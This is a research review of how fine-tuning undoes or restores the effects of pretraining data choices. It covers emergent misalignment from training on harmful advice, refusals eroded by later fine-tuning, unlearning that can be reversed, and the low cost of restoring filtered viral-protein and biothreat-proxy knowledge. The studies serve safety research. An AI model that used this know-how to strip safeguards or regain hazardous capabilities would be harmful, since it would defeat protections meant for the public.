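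Tice and colleagues looked for that kind of drift by fine-tuning their post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions, and misalignment stayed roughly the same. But fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, financial or sports advice made all four of their main models broadly misaligned, including the one trained on positive documents.

Newer work addresses which later training reverses alignment. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), examples are most likely to trigger reversion when the aligned model's predictions differ most from the fine-tuning targets. That would help explain why Python exercises did little harm. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang (2026) separates a rebound force, which depends on how aligned the model already is and how narrow its output distribution is,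 from a driving force that comes from the new data. Huang also found that models that had lost their alignment regained it faster when trained on the aligning data again, so some effect of the original training had remained after the behaviour disappeared.

### Content that later training hides

Benchmark contamination, in which test questions get into the training data, is a useful case of upweighted content because the questions are easy to trace. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued pretraining four open models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens. In one version of each run, they put five copies of the test items from a school mathematics benchmark and a programming benchmark into the first 2 billion tokens.

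The contaminated models' scores rose immediately, then fell. After training on more than 23 billion clean tokens, these models scored about the same as their uncontaminated counterparts. A developer who measured only default behavior would have concluded that the contamination had been undone.

Kocyigit and Yildirim then gave both versions the same post-training on the benchmarks' official training questions, which included no test items, and the gap returned. It exceeded 2 percentage points in all but one case and reached 4 points for the smallest model. After supervised fine-tuning, the advantage appeared only on the contaminated benchmarks, which suggests memorization of the test items. After reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, a smaller advantage also appeared on similar benchmarks that had not leaked. The error bars do not cover variation between training runs, so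 the size of any single gap is uncertain, but the pattern held across both model families.

*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that further training can weaken the effect of upweighting. Schaeffer and colleagues pretrained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on corpora containing up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test set. Extending pretraining with fresh text diluted the effect of the copies. Fine-tuning on the benchmark's training questions lowered the test-set loss of models that had seen fewer than ten copies, but raised it for models that had seen more. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the heavily contaminated models were forgetting some of what they had memorized.

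These results can be reconciled, because Schaeffer and colleagues compared each model with itself before and after fine-tuning, while Kocyigit and Yildirim compared contaminated models with clean ones. A model can forget part of a memorized solution and still outperform a model that never saw it. Schaeffer's models also relied on the exact wording of the problems, since rewording them lowered the models' scores to the level of clean models. Later training probably erodes memory of exact wording, but a developer can't assume that it has removed everything else the model learned from the text.

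### Why the timing of the extra text matters

Two models can do equally well on a kind of text but differ in how long they retain that ability as training continues. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues showed this with text about music in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026). They pretrained 135-million-parameter models on about 10 billion tokens of web text, with none, some or all of a small music dataset mixed in. They then trained every model on the music data until it stopped improving, and finally on 200 million tokens of chemistry text.

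Before training on chemistry, the models had almost the same loss on music. Afterwards, those with more music in pretraining had forgotten less of it. The benefit did not come just from training on more music. When Feng and colleagues gave every model one pass through the dataset, moving more of that pass into pretraining made the immediate loss worse but improved retention. The broader finding that early exposure helps retention also held at 1 billion parameters.

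Upweighting may not be fully reversed even if later training brings the team's model to the same loss on forum text as a model that never had the extra threads, because the two models might still respond differently to the next round of fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues studied skills that a developer wants to keep, so applying their result to habits that a developer wants to remove is an extrapolation, but there is no obvious reason why training would work differently for unwanted habits.

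The results for safety data are more complicated. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. Each model trained only on safe text until the researchers added rewritten harmful documents and examples of refusals, which they did from the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. The models differed most clearly after the researchers fine-tuned them on ordinary mathematics problems. With standard text generation, the models that got the safety data from the 20% mark resisted harmful prompts best. Adding the data from the start worked best only with a decoding method that discards continuations the model associates with a warning tag.

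The effects of early safety data can survive later fine-tuning, but introducing it earlier isn't always better. The models that started sooner also saw more safety data in total, so the effects of timing and quantity are hard to separate. Sam and colleagues point out that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of safety data, so quantity alone can't explain the results.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) controlled for quantity more closely. They wrote a constitution, a list of values for an AI assistant, and inserted short first-person reflections based on it into about 10% of the pretraining documents. The reflections made up about 0.55% of the training mixture. One 3-billion-parameter model was trained on them throughout its 500 billion tokens, and another was trained on the same reflections only at the end. The first model chose the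 risky option in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often than the second.

This seems to conflict with the finding that training on a billion tokens late in the run can shift a default almost completely. The results probably differ because Tice and colleagues wrote their documents around the situations in the test, while the dilemmas here were unlike anything in the reflections. Late in training, changing a default for particular situations may take less data than changing a general disposition.

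Minder and colleagues also found an effect of the reflections that post-training could not have produced. They removed every fine-tuning example that cited a given article of the constitution, then tested the model on prompts that called for that article. The model that had seen the reflections in pretraining still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate, on average, while a model without the reflections never cited it.

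Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened the values of all the models, although those with early reflections stayed ahead of the others. Refusals were much less durable. The success rate of direct requests for harmful content rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Replaying only 3,000 safety examples alongside the chemistry was enough to keep the rate at about 2% for every model.

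### Removing the examples and retraining

A developer who still has the training data can take a more direct approach by finding the examples that caused an unwanted habit, removing them, and repeating that stage of training. In 2026 researchers tried this on the fine-tuning stage of Olmo 3 7B, and it rarely worked.

The researchers started from the midtrained model and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the original fine-tuning set. They chose several habits that became more common, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of a question and telling people that their feelings are valid. They then scored each example by how much it seemed to contribute to a habit, using four families of methods that ranged from estimates based on the model's gradients to asking another language model. Removing the top-scoring 10% or 25% of examples and retraining generally weakened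 the habit no more than removing the same number at random. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone also brought out many of the habits. Deleting the bold markers from the training examples didn't make bold text less common in the model's answers.

Refusal was the main exception. Removing the examples that seemed to cause it made the model refuse less, and adding them to the coding-only data brought refusals back. The methods also worked when the researchers planted a habit by mixing 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. The language-model judge found 97% of the bad examples, and removing the examples it flagged cut the rate of misaligned answers from 18.7% to zero.

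The researchers' best guess is that fine-tuning mostly triggers these habits rather than teaching them. Olmo 3's midtraining already includes conversations and worked reasoning, so almost any fine-tuning may switch the model into behaving like an assistant, which brings out the habits too. In support of this guess, when they fine-tuned a checkpoint from before midtraining on a narrow set of examples, the model reproduced the habits less fully.

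Readers raised objections in the published discussion. One ran a quick replication in which removing bold from a different selection of examples did reduce bold answers. Its starting model already used bold in 69% of answers, compared with 29% in the original, though the questions may have differed. Another reader suggested that the features responsible are spread so thinly through the text that no filter would pick them out. One of the researchers agreed, in reply to a further comment, that the work doesn't apply to filtering pretraining data. The work does show that repeating only the last stage of training may not remove a habit that came from an earlier stage.

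### Which kind of undoing is cheap

The team that added too much online argument could change the model's default with little further training. The late intervention by Tice and colleagues used 0.2% as many tokens as the training before it. For a trillion-token corpus, that would be 2 billion tokens, compared with the 89 billion tokens of argument the team added. This estimate is probably optimistic, since changing how a model writes is harder than changing which of two listed actions it chooses. But the model has learned both forum argument and other kinds of text, so the team can move the default in either direction.

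None of these experiments shows an easy and reliable way to erase what the model learned from the extra threads. Unlearning methods are designed to do this, but they may only suppress the knowledge. Few developers would mind the remaining knowledge if the upweighted text was online argument about films and tax policy. But if it was private correspondence or instructions for making a weapon, that knowledge would be the main problem, and upweighting the text could be harder to undo than filtering it out.

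## How much further training restores a removed body of knowledge?

The team that filtered out online argument has to teach its model something the model never learned. The most detailed measurements of how much training that takes come from medicine. Medical text is harmless, medical papers and exam questions are plentiful, and biology is close enough to medicine that testing it shows what else a filter damages. Rathi and Radford chose medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities.

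### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

It is easy to mistake the 30-fold and 7,000-fold figures in Rathi and Radford's work for restoration costs. To get them, they took a filtered model's loss on medical text and worked out how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

slowdown = compute spent on the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for equal medical loss.

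This measures how much knowledge is missing, not how much further training would restore it. The 7,000-fold figure is also less certain than the smaller one. The paper describes its models as spanning about two orders of magnitude in compute, and 7,000 is nearly four, so the figure presumably relies on extrapolating the unfiltered models' curve to sizes that weren't trained.

To measure restoration separately from the slowdown, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, an archive of biomedical research, until its loss on such papers matched the unfiltered model's. At 1.8 billion parameters, reversing token removal took about nine times as many tokens as reversing document filtering, although the slowdown from token removal was more than 200 times as large. A filter that causes a much larger slowdown therefore doesn't necessarily take proportionally more training to reverse.

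### Fifty passages of medicine

Glarou and Jaggi repeated this test in November 2026 with models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, and found that a tiny amount of further training restored the knowledge removed by document filtering. Their deliberately broad filter removed a fifth of the corpus, including 99% of the medical documents, but more than half of the documents it removed weren't medical.

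The largest filtered model matched the unfiltered model of the same size after further training on about 100,000 tokens of PubMed papers, or about 0.0005% of the 20.6 billion tokens in its pretraining. That is two or three updates of 40,960 tokens each, or about 50 passages of 2,048 tokens. The unfiltered model's pretraining had included roughly 4 billion tokens of the kind of text that the filter removed.

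Measured by the share of earlier training needed to undo it, filtering is far easier to reverse than upweighting. Tice and colleagues needed 0.2% of the earlier training to shift a default, 400 times the 0.0005% that restored the medical loss. For a model pretrained on a trillion tokens, 0.0005% is 5 million tokens, or a few thousand forum threads.

But 50 passages can't contain much medical knowledge, so either the filter had removed very little, or the loss on PubMed papers is a poor measure of that knowledge.

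### Learning the genre before the facts

Glarou and Jaggi also tracked each model's loss on the correct answers to medical questions, which tests knowledge more directly. This loss barely changed during fine-tuning. The table shows the gap, in nats per answer token, between each document-filtered model and the unfiltered model of the same size, both before fine-tuning and at the point where the filtered model matched the unfiltered one on PubMed.

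| Model size | Gap on medical answers before fine-tuning | Gap when PubMed loss matched |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| 224 million | 1.26 | 1.32 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 1.54 |

A gap of 1.54 nats means the filtered model gives each token of the correct answer about a fifth of the probability the unfiltered model gives it. On PubMed papers, the filtered model started only 0.23 nats behind, and it closed that gap without getting any better at the answers. Glarou and Jaggi don't list the corresponding figures for their largest model.

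Some of the increase in loss may come from the format, since research papers aren't written as questions and answers. At 521 million parameters, the loss on general-knowledge answers also rose, by 0.09 nats. Subtracting that rise still leaves the loss on medical answers slightly higher than before.

The choice of reference point, an unfiltered model that was not fine-tuned on papers, probably explains much of the result. All these models learned from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, most of which read differently from a research paper. Two or three updates on papers teach a model the conventions of the genre, such as section headings, hedged conclusions and statistics in brackets. Only the filtered model got these updates. The unfiltered model would presumably have improved with them too, so the filtered model may have made up for missing knowledge with familiarity with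 the genre. A fairer comparison would give both models the same fine-tuning.

A model that learns the style of medical writing before the facts may also get better at sounding right when it is wrong. Rathi and Radford asked chat versions of their largest models common health questions and used another language model to grade the replies. Answers from the token-filtered models scored at least ten times lower for correctness than the unfiltered model's. Some were gibberish, but others were coherent and false. For example, one listed cancer and heart disease among the conditions that dry lips can indicate. These models had no further training on medical text after filtering. Brief training on PubMed papers might give them a more professional tone without making their answers more accurate, but Glarou and Jaggi measured only losses, not the quality of written answers.

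A model pretrained without online arguments might learn from a few thousand forum threads to interrupt, quote and concede like a forum user, without learning the rarer abbreviations.

### A case where the ability came back

Further training restored more of the removed knowledge in the experiments reported in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, published in October 2026. A protein language model learns from amino acid sequences much as a text model learns from words, but it fills in hidden positions instead of predicting the next one. The researchers pretrained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on about 315 billion tokens each, with and without viral proteins. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the sequences.

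Further training on the withheld proteins brought the loss back to the unfiltered level at every model size within 1.4 billion tokens, about 0.4% of pretraining. The researchers estimated that renting the computing time for the largest model would cost $47 to $79.

Further training restored a useful ability as well as familiarity with the genre. The researchers tested how well each model's ranking of mutations by their effect on a protein matched laboratory measurements. At 3 billion parameters, the average score on viral proteins returned to the unfiltered level after 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), or about $16 to $23. The loss took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs to recover. In medicine the order was reversed, and the loss recovered before the answers did.

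The amount of training text may explain the contrast. The medical runs reached their target after about 100,000 tokens, far too few to cover the removed domain, while the protein runs continued through hundreds of millions of tokens from the domain itself. If Glarou and Jaggi had set parity on medical answers as their target, reaching it would certainly have taken more training, but we can't work out how much more from their token counts.

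In the 650-million-parameter model, the loss on non-viral proteins had risen by 0.011 to 0.026 nats by the time viral performance recovered. This was more than the change from filtering itself, which was no more than 0.008 nats, but small compared with the viral gap of about 0.4 nats that the training closed. Although viral performance recovered on average, the restored models remained somewhat behind on a few individual viral tests.

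### Restoring with the wrong kind of text

A developer may not have the withheld text. The protein researchers tested two sets of labelled laboratory measurements as substitutes, using models with 3 billion parameters. One set covered both viral and non-viral proteins, and the other covered only non-viral proteins, which the original filter would have allowed. They scored the models by rank correlation, which is 1 when a model's ranking of the mutations matches the laboratory ranking exactly and 0 when the two rankings are unrelated.

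Before any of this training, the filtered model was about 0.12 behind the unfiltered one on the viral tests. What the labelled data achieved depends on the comparison:

| Fine-tuning data | Gap closed, against the unfiltered model as it was | Remaining gap, against the unfiltered model given the same data |
|---|---|---|
| Viral and non-viral measurements | 82% | 0.063 |
| Non-viral measurements only | 63% | 0.091 |

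After both models train on the same measurements, about half of the original gap between them remains in one case and more than three quarters in the other. The filtered model seems to make up most of its deficit only when compared with the unfiltered model's performance before this training, because the unfiltered model improves too. A model that had first trained on the withheld proteins finished within 0.001 of the unfiltered model on the mixed data and within 0.003 on the non-viral data.

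This is the clearest evidence that a deficit can survive ordinary fine-tuning and still be cheap to remove. Labelled examples taught the filtered model the task but didn't replace the broad body of text it had missed. Further training on the right text fixed the problem for under $80, but someone who had tried only task data might have concluded that filtering did permanent harm.

The protein results come from one training run per model, and from a kind of model that performs fairly poorly on viral proteins to begin with. Pretraining also stopped at 150,000 steps, less than a third of the original models' training length. The damage from filtering was still growing then, so a longer run would probably have left more to restore.

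### Do larger models cost more to restore?

Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to catch up. Glarou and Jaggi's results for document filtering follow the same pattern. Their smallest model needed 0.13 million tokens, about 0.006% of its pretraining, and their largest needed 0.10 million, or 0.0005%.

In the protein models, the compute and the share of tokens rose. For the two smaller models, the table gives how much training it took to restore the loss on viruses that infect bacteria and on unclassified viruses. For the largest, it gives the reported viral loss recovery. The token shares are calculated from the reported compute and checkpoints.

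| Model size | Compute | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | about 0.1% |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | about 0.3% |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | 0.25–0.42% |

The results disagree partly because the researchers set their training budgets differently. Glarou and Jaggi gave each model about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model nine times larger trained on nine times as much text. If restoration had taken the same number of tokens at both sizes, that number would have been one-ninth as large a share of the larger model's training budget. The protein researchers used the same 315 billion tokens at every size, so model size didn't affect their shares in this way.

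That can't be the whole explanation, because the absolute number of tokens needed also moved in different directions. It fell slightly in the medical models and rose roughly threefold between the protein models of 150 million and 650 million parameters. Larger protein models learned faster from each update, but they had so much more to catch up on that they needed more tokens overall. In Glarou and Jaggi's two largest models, the gap on PubMed papers was almost the same, at 0.23 and 0.21 nats. When the gap stays the same size, a model that learns faster needs fewer tokens to close it.

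The protein trend is also less certain for the largest model. The researchers tested the 3-billion-parameter model's loss at only four points during restoration, so the range for the share of tokens it needed includes the entire range for the 650-million-parameter model. That share may have levelled off, but total compute clearly rises because each token takes more compute in a larger model. None of these results justifies a forecast for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

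### A budget that ran out before parity

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained the largest language models in this group, with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. They tested the models on public questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Before any further training, the filtered models still had some of this knowledge. On questions that other models couldn't guess from the answer choices alone, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered ones 34% to 35%. Guessing would earn 25%, so filtering removed about half of the above-chance score.

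O'Brien and colleagues then trained their filtered models on up to 305 million tokens to try to restore the missing knowledge. According to *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of the work by EleutherAI, one of the groups behind it, scores rose but the filtered models remained noticeably worse than the unfiltered one. Full restoration would therefore take more than 305 million tokens. The protein researchers describe that figure as the amount needed to recover the lost performance, but O'Brien and colleagues say only that their models resisted training up to that point.

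This is about 3,000 times as many tokens as Glarou and Jaggi needed to restore the loss on PubMed. The model was larger and the domain different, but the choice of measure probably matters more. A model can lower its loss by learning the style of scientific papers, but that isn't enough to answer questions about specific facts. The 305 million tokens are also only 0.055% of pretraining, well below the 0.25% to 0.42% that restored the largest protein model. The two results don't contradict each other, since the attempt on the 6.9-billion-parameter models may have ended too early.

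The need for repeated exposures would help explain the shortfall, since this training went through the papers only twice. The unfiltered model was trained on the same facts in many kinds of text over a much longer period.

Suitable text cost far more than computing time, which was not a serious obstacle. The protein researchers estimate that one such training run cost about $50, although the restoration was incomplete. O'Brien and colleagues cite a figure of over $200,000 for creating the papers and test questions they used, along with similar sets for other subjects, and expect that an outsider might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on good data. A developer who kept the withheld text would avoid most of that expense.

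When a question came with a short passage that contained the answer, the filtered models scored almost as well as the unfiltered model, according to EleutherAI. Filtering had removed facts but left the ability to read and apply them largely intact. For a harmless domain, such as online argument or a medical specialty, a developer might therefore supply the missing text when someone asks about it instead of training the model further. This works when a few passages are enough, but it would be a poor substitute for the broad familiarity that helps with following an argument full of unexplained references.

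### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

A developer who doesn't want a model to have certain knowledge can use unlearning instead of filtering. If filtering prevents the model from learning that knowledge while unlearning only hides it, filtering should take more training to reverse.

Rathi and Radford found that medical knowledge returned faster after unlearning than after filtering. For unlearning they used RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which trains a finished model to produce near-random internal activations on medical text while keeping its activations on other text the same. RMU initially raised medical loss more than filtering did, but the loss fell almost immediately during fine-tuning. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on filtered documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens to recover as the RMU model. Loss masking required three times as many and token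 removal thirteen times as many, and the differences widened as models grew.

O'Brien and colleagues saw an even sharper contrast when they fine-tuned their models on general encyclopedia text, which taught nothing about the removed domain. The filtered models' scores on that domain did not rise. Knowledge the team had suppressed with a different unlearning method came back, so the model must still have had it.

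Glarou and Jaggi combined the approaches. They applied RMU to models whose documents they had already filtered, and also developed active suppression, which works against the removed domain throughout pretraining. An ordinary update changes the model's parameters θ so as to lower its loss on the retained text:

θ ← θ − η∇L(retained text).

Here η is the learning rate, and ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. After every 50 such updates, they took one step the other way, on the most clearly medical documents:

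θ ← θ + cη∇L(medical text).

This makes the medical text less predictable. The factor c was 5 for most models and 3 for the largest. The actual optimizers adjust these steps in more complicated ways, but the signs are the same. The procedure added about 2% to the compute used for pretraining. The next table shows how many million tokens of PubMed papers it took to match the unfiltered model's loss.

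| Model size | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering and RMU | Document filtering and active suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, active suppression increased the further training needed to restore the knowledge by a factor of 20, while adding RMU to document filtering increased it by about half. Token filtering roughly doubled it, compared with a ninefold increase in Rathi and Radford's results. The studies used different thresholds and model sizes, so the exact ratio between token and document filtering is uncertain.

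The size of the initial gap was a poor predictor of how much training was needed to close it. At 1.03 billion parameters, document filtering alone left the model 0.21 nats behind on PubMed. Adding RMU increased the gap to about 4 nats, but the model needed only 0.05 million more tokens to catch up. Active suppression produced a gap of about 8 nats, twice as large as RMU's, but took 14 times as many tokens to reverse. In a variant where pretraining and suppression shared the optimizer's running record of past updates, a smaller model started even further behind and then recovered most of the loss within a few steps. A large gap may close quickly if further training only has to undo a superficial change.

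The timing of the reversed updates mattered more than how much they disturbed the model. Glarou and Jaggi also applied the same updates to a finished 521-million-parameter model, and this increased the further training needed to restore the removed knowledge by only 6%, compared with a factor of 13.5 when the updates were applied during pretraining. They suggest that medical and general abilities need time to separate inside the model before suppression can target one of them. Starting suppression after 60% of pretraining made the knowledge somewhat harder to restore, but it also did more harm to the model's knowledge of biology, at least in the 521-million-parameter model.

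Teaching models falsehoods was less effective. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote papers from the removed domain to contain wrong information and mixed them into the last stage of pretraining. The models then learned the real facts slightly more slowly, but they were not convincingly better protected than models trained with filtering alone. Sometimes the false papers raised the models' test scores, perhaps by teaching them which answers sound like biology.

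These results are mildly reassuring for someone worried about making a mistake with a filter. The ignorance left by an ordinary filter seems easier to correct than a deliberate effort to make a model unable to learn. Even the suppressed 1.03-billion-parameter model needed PubMed text equal to only 0.010% of its pretraining. But the earlier objection applies here too, because the suppressed 521-million-parameter model restored its loss long before its knowledge. When it matched its twin on PubMed papers, it was still 2.3 nats behind on medical answers.

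### Text from the wrong year

Sometimes pretraining data lacks a body of text only because the text did not exist when the developer collected the data. Longpre and colleagues used such gaps to study whether fine-tuning makes up for missing pretraining data. They pretrained four models of 1.5 billion parameters on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022. They then chose five tasks with dated examples from news, Twitter and science. They fine-tuned every model on each period's training examples and tested each fine-tuned model on every period's test examples.

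Each year between the pretraining data and the test data lowered scores by 0.41 points on average, even after fine-tuning. The drop ranged from 0.23 points on a Twitter task and a science task to 0.73 on a news task. Each year between the fine-tuning data and the test data lowered scores by 2.84 points, about seven times as much.

Recent fine-tuning data therefore mattered much more than recent pretraining data, but did not fully replace it. For a model with 20 million parameters, the average pretraining penalty was only 0.08 points and did not consistently vary with the number of years. Very small models may not learn enough about a period to lose anything when its text is missing.

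Performance also fell faster when the test data came from after the pretraining data than when it came from before. Text up to 2019 contains nothing about the events of 2022, so training on it resembles filtering. Text up to 2022 probably covers 2016, but that year makes up a smaller share of the total, which resembles the mild dilution of other text when a developer upweights something. Missing text did more harm than diluted text, which fits the proposed asymmetry. However, old web pages also disappear, so the later collections may have lost some of the older text altogether.

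These penalties remain after fine-tuning on a task, so they don't measure how much training it would take to restore the missing years. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned their models on dated examples of tasks such as summarizing news, but not on general web text from the years the models had missed. In the protein experiments, training on labelled task data also left a gap, and training on the withheld sequences closed it. A few billion tokens of newer web text might do the same for an out-of-date model.

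## What does toxicity filtering do to a model's ability to recognise toxicity?

Developers filter toxic text out of pretraining data mainly so that their models won't write it. But a developer may later want the same model to moderate a forum, which requires recognizing toxic text. This depends less on knowing facts than on telling similar texts apart, so the results from medicine may not apply.

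### What fine-tuning left behind

The main evidence comes from Longpre and colleagues, who pretrained models of 1.5 billion parameters on C4 and on the Pile, a collection of 22 sources that include books, research papers, code and web pages. They scored the toxicity of every document with Perspective and trained a separate model for each of five thresholds, removing documents that scored above 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. For another model, they filtered documents using the list of obscene words from the first version of C4. They also trained a model on C4 without the 8% of documents that had the lowest toxicity scores.

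Longpre and colleagues tested how well models identify toxicity on three labelled datasets. Social Bias Frames covers offensive stereotypes. Toxigen consists of machine-generated statements about minority groups, many of them subtle. DynaHate contains several kinds of hateful speech, collected in rounds of deliberately difficult examples. They used the third and fourth rounds.

Before each test they fine-tuned the model on training examples from the same collection, for 10,000 updates of 128 examples each. This is roughly what a developer would do to build a moderation tool, so any gap between the models is what remained after that training. The score is

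AUC = P(the model rates a random toxic text above a random harmless one),

given as a percentage. Guessing earns 50. The table shows the results for C4. The last two columns give the average percentage change from the unfiltered model in identification and in how often the model wrote toxic text.

| Documents removed | Data kept | Social Bias Frames | Toxigen | DynaHate 3 | DynaHate 4 | Identification | Toxic writing |
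|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic | 92.2% | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| None | 100% | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.95 | 97.7% | 90.7 | 91.3 | 87.7 | 83.4 | −0.7% | 0 |
| Above 0.9 | 94.9% | 90.4 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 83.9 | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Above 0.7 | 85.8% | 90.5 | 90.5 | 86.1 | 82.8 | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Above 0.5 | 75.8% | 89.8 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 | −1.8% | −35.0% |
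| Above 0.3 | 60.8% | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Word list | 78.6% | 89.8 | 90.7 | 87.0 | 81.8 | −1.8% | −25.6% |

Every filter aimed at toxic text lowered the average score for identifying toxicity, on both the Pile and C4, though most lowered it only slightly. The strictest filter on C4 lowered the average by 5.2%, or about 4.6 points, and nearly all of that drop came from DynaHate. On DynaHate's fourth round, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6, so the model misranked 24% of pairs instead of 16%. The Toxigen score fell by less than a point.

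Perspective's scores may explain why the strictest threshold did so much more damage. A score estimates the probability that a reader would call the text toxic, so a threshold of 0.3 removes many documents that most readers would accept. These include borderline documents, which a model may need to learn to tell toxic text from acceptable text. But filtering the Pile at the same threshold kept about the same share of the data and lowered performance by only 2.7%, with the score on the fourth DynaHate round falling from 84.1 to 81.3. Longpre and colleagues trained each model once, so the 8.6-point drop on C4 may be partly due to chance.

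Removing the least toxic text gave the best C4 scores on all four tests. This is the closest the study comes to upweighting toxic text, because the remaining text makes up a larger share of the data. This filtering also made the model write toxic text more often. Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should protect the model's ability to identify toxicity during pretraining and reduce toxic writing afterwards, because methods for reducing it already existed.

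Earlier work supports the second half of that advice. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) gave a 1.4-billion-parameter model toxic prompts and drew 25 continuations of each. For 87% of the prompts, at least one continuation was toxic. Removing 78% of the training documents reduced this to 41%, but training on all the documents and screening the output with a separate classifier reduced it to 31%.

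### Toxic text or just less text?

A filter that removes 39% of a corpus also removes a lot of non-toxic text. Longpre and colleagues trained all the models for the same number of updates, about 185 billion tokens, so the filtered models trained on as much text as the others, but it was less varied and more repetitive. The study lacks the obvious control, which is to remove the same number of documents at random.

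Some of the paper's other experiments partly fill this gap. A quality filter that kept only 46% of C4 raised toxicity identification by 1.8%, so losing half the corpus doesn't in itself do harm, although removing low-quality text may have made up for the lost variety. The Pile allows a closer comparison because two of its filters removed similar amounts of data. Removing code and mathematics cut 19.1% of the data and raised identification by 0.2%, while removing everything that Perspective scored above 0.5 cut 19.3% and lowered it by 1.6%.

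But code contains very little about how people treat each other, so removing it is likely to do little harm here. Removing books, at 6.9% of the Pile, lowered identification by 1.3%, and removing a collection of web pages popular on Reddit, also 6.9%, lowered it by 1.5%. Books and web pages have the highest concentration of text that Perspective flags, but they are also the most varied sources, so these experiments can't show whether the loss of toxic text or the loss of variety caused the drop. A model probably learns to recognize abuse partly from abuse and partly from a wide range of writing about people.

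*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested toxicity filtering on small models, but measured social bias rather than the ability to identify toxicity. Dropping every toxic sentence, 3.4% of the corpus, reduced bias and slightly reduced general performance. The researchers also ran a control that Longpre and colleagues lacked, dropping the same number of non-toxic sentences instead. Performance fell by the same amount, but bias did not fall as far. The performance loss therefore came from shrinking the corpus, while removing toxic text specifically caused the further drop in bias. This suggests that the general decline in question answering that Longpre and colleagues saw after toxicity filtering, up to 2.7% on average, may have little to do with toxicity.

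The C4 figures are also somewhat noisy. Longpre and colleagues list two sets of scores for unfiltered C4, one beside the toxicity filters and one beside the quality filters. The Social Bias Frames score is 91.2 in one and 93.1 in the other, so a difference of a point or two on a single test means little. The averages over the four tests are almost identical, at 88.9 and 88.8, so the strictest filter lowers the average by about 5% against either.

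### Adding the worst of the internet

Li and colleagues, whose toy experiment suggested that rare features end up tangled with common ones, pretrained versions of Olmo-1B on clean data with toxic text added. The clean data was about 20 billion tokens of C4, and the toxic text came from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, training two models at each step.

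The more 4chan text a model had trained on, the better it identified toxicity in Toxigen. This test was less demanding than the earlier one because Li and colleagues didn't fine-tune the models, but put four worked examples in the prompt and asked for a yes or no.

Olmo-1B has 384 attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. For each head, Li and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple linear classifier to separate toxic from harmless texts using only that head's activations. Average probe accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in a model trained on 25% 4chan data than in a model trained on none. However, the model trained with 4chan had more heads whose probes were very accurate.

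Those heads matter for steering, which changes a model's output without retraining it. Li and colleagues took the 30 heads with the most accurate probes and, as the model wrote, pushed their activations in the direction the probes associated with harmless text. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful output, ordinary fine-tuning, and preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows Perspective's toxicity ratings, from 0 to 100, for each model's continuations of Toxigen prompts, and each model's loss on ordinary web text in nats per token.

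| Treatment | Toxicity, no 4chan | Loss | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |

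The model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. With medium steering, it scored 8.2 for toxicity, compared with 28.3 for the clean model.

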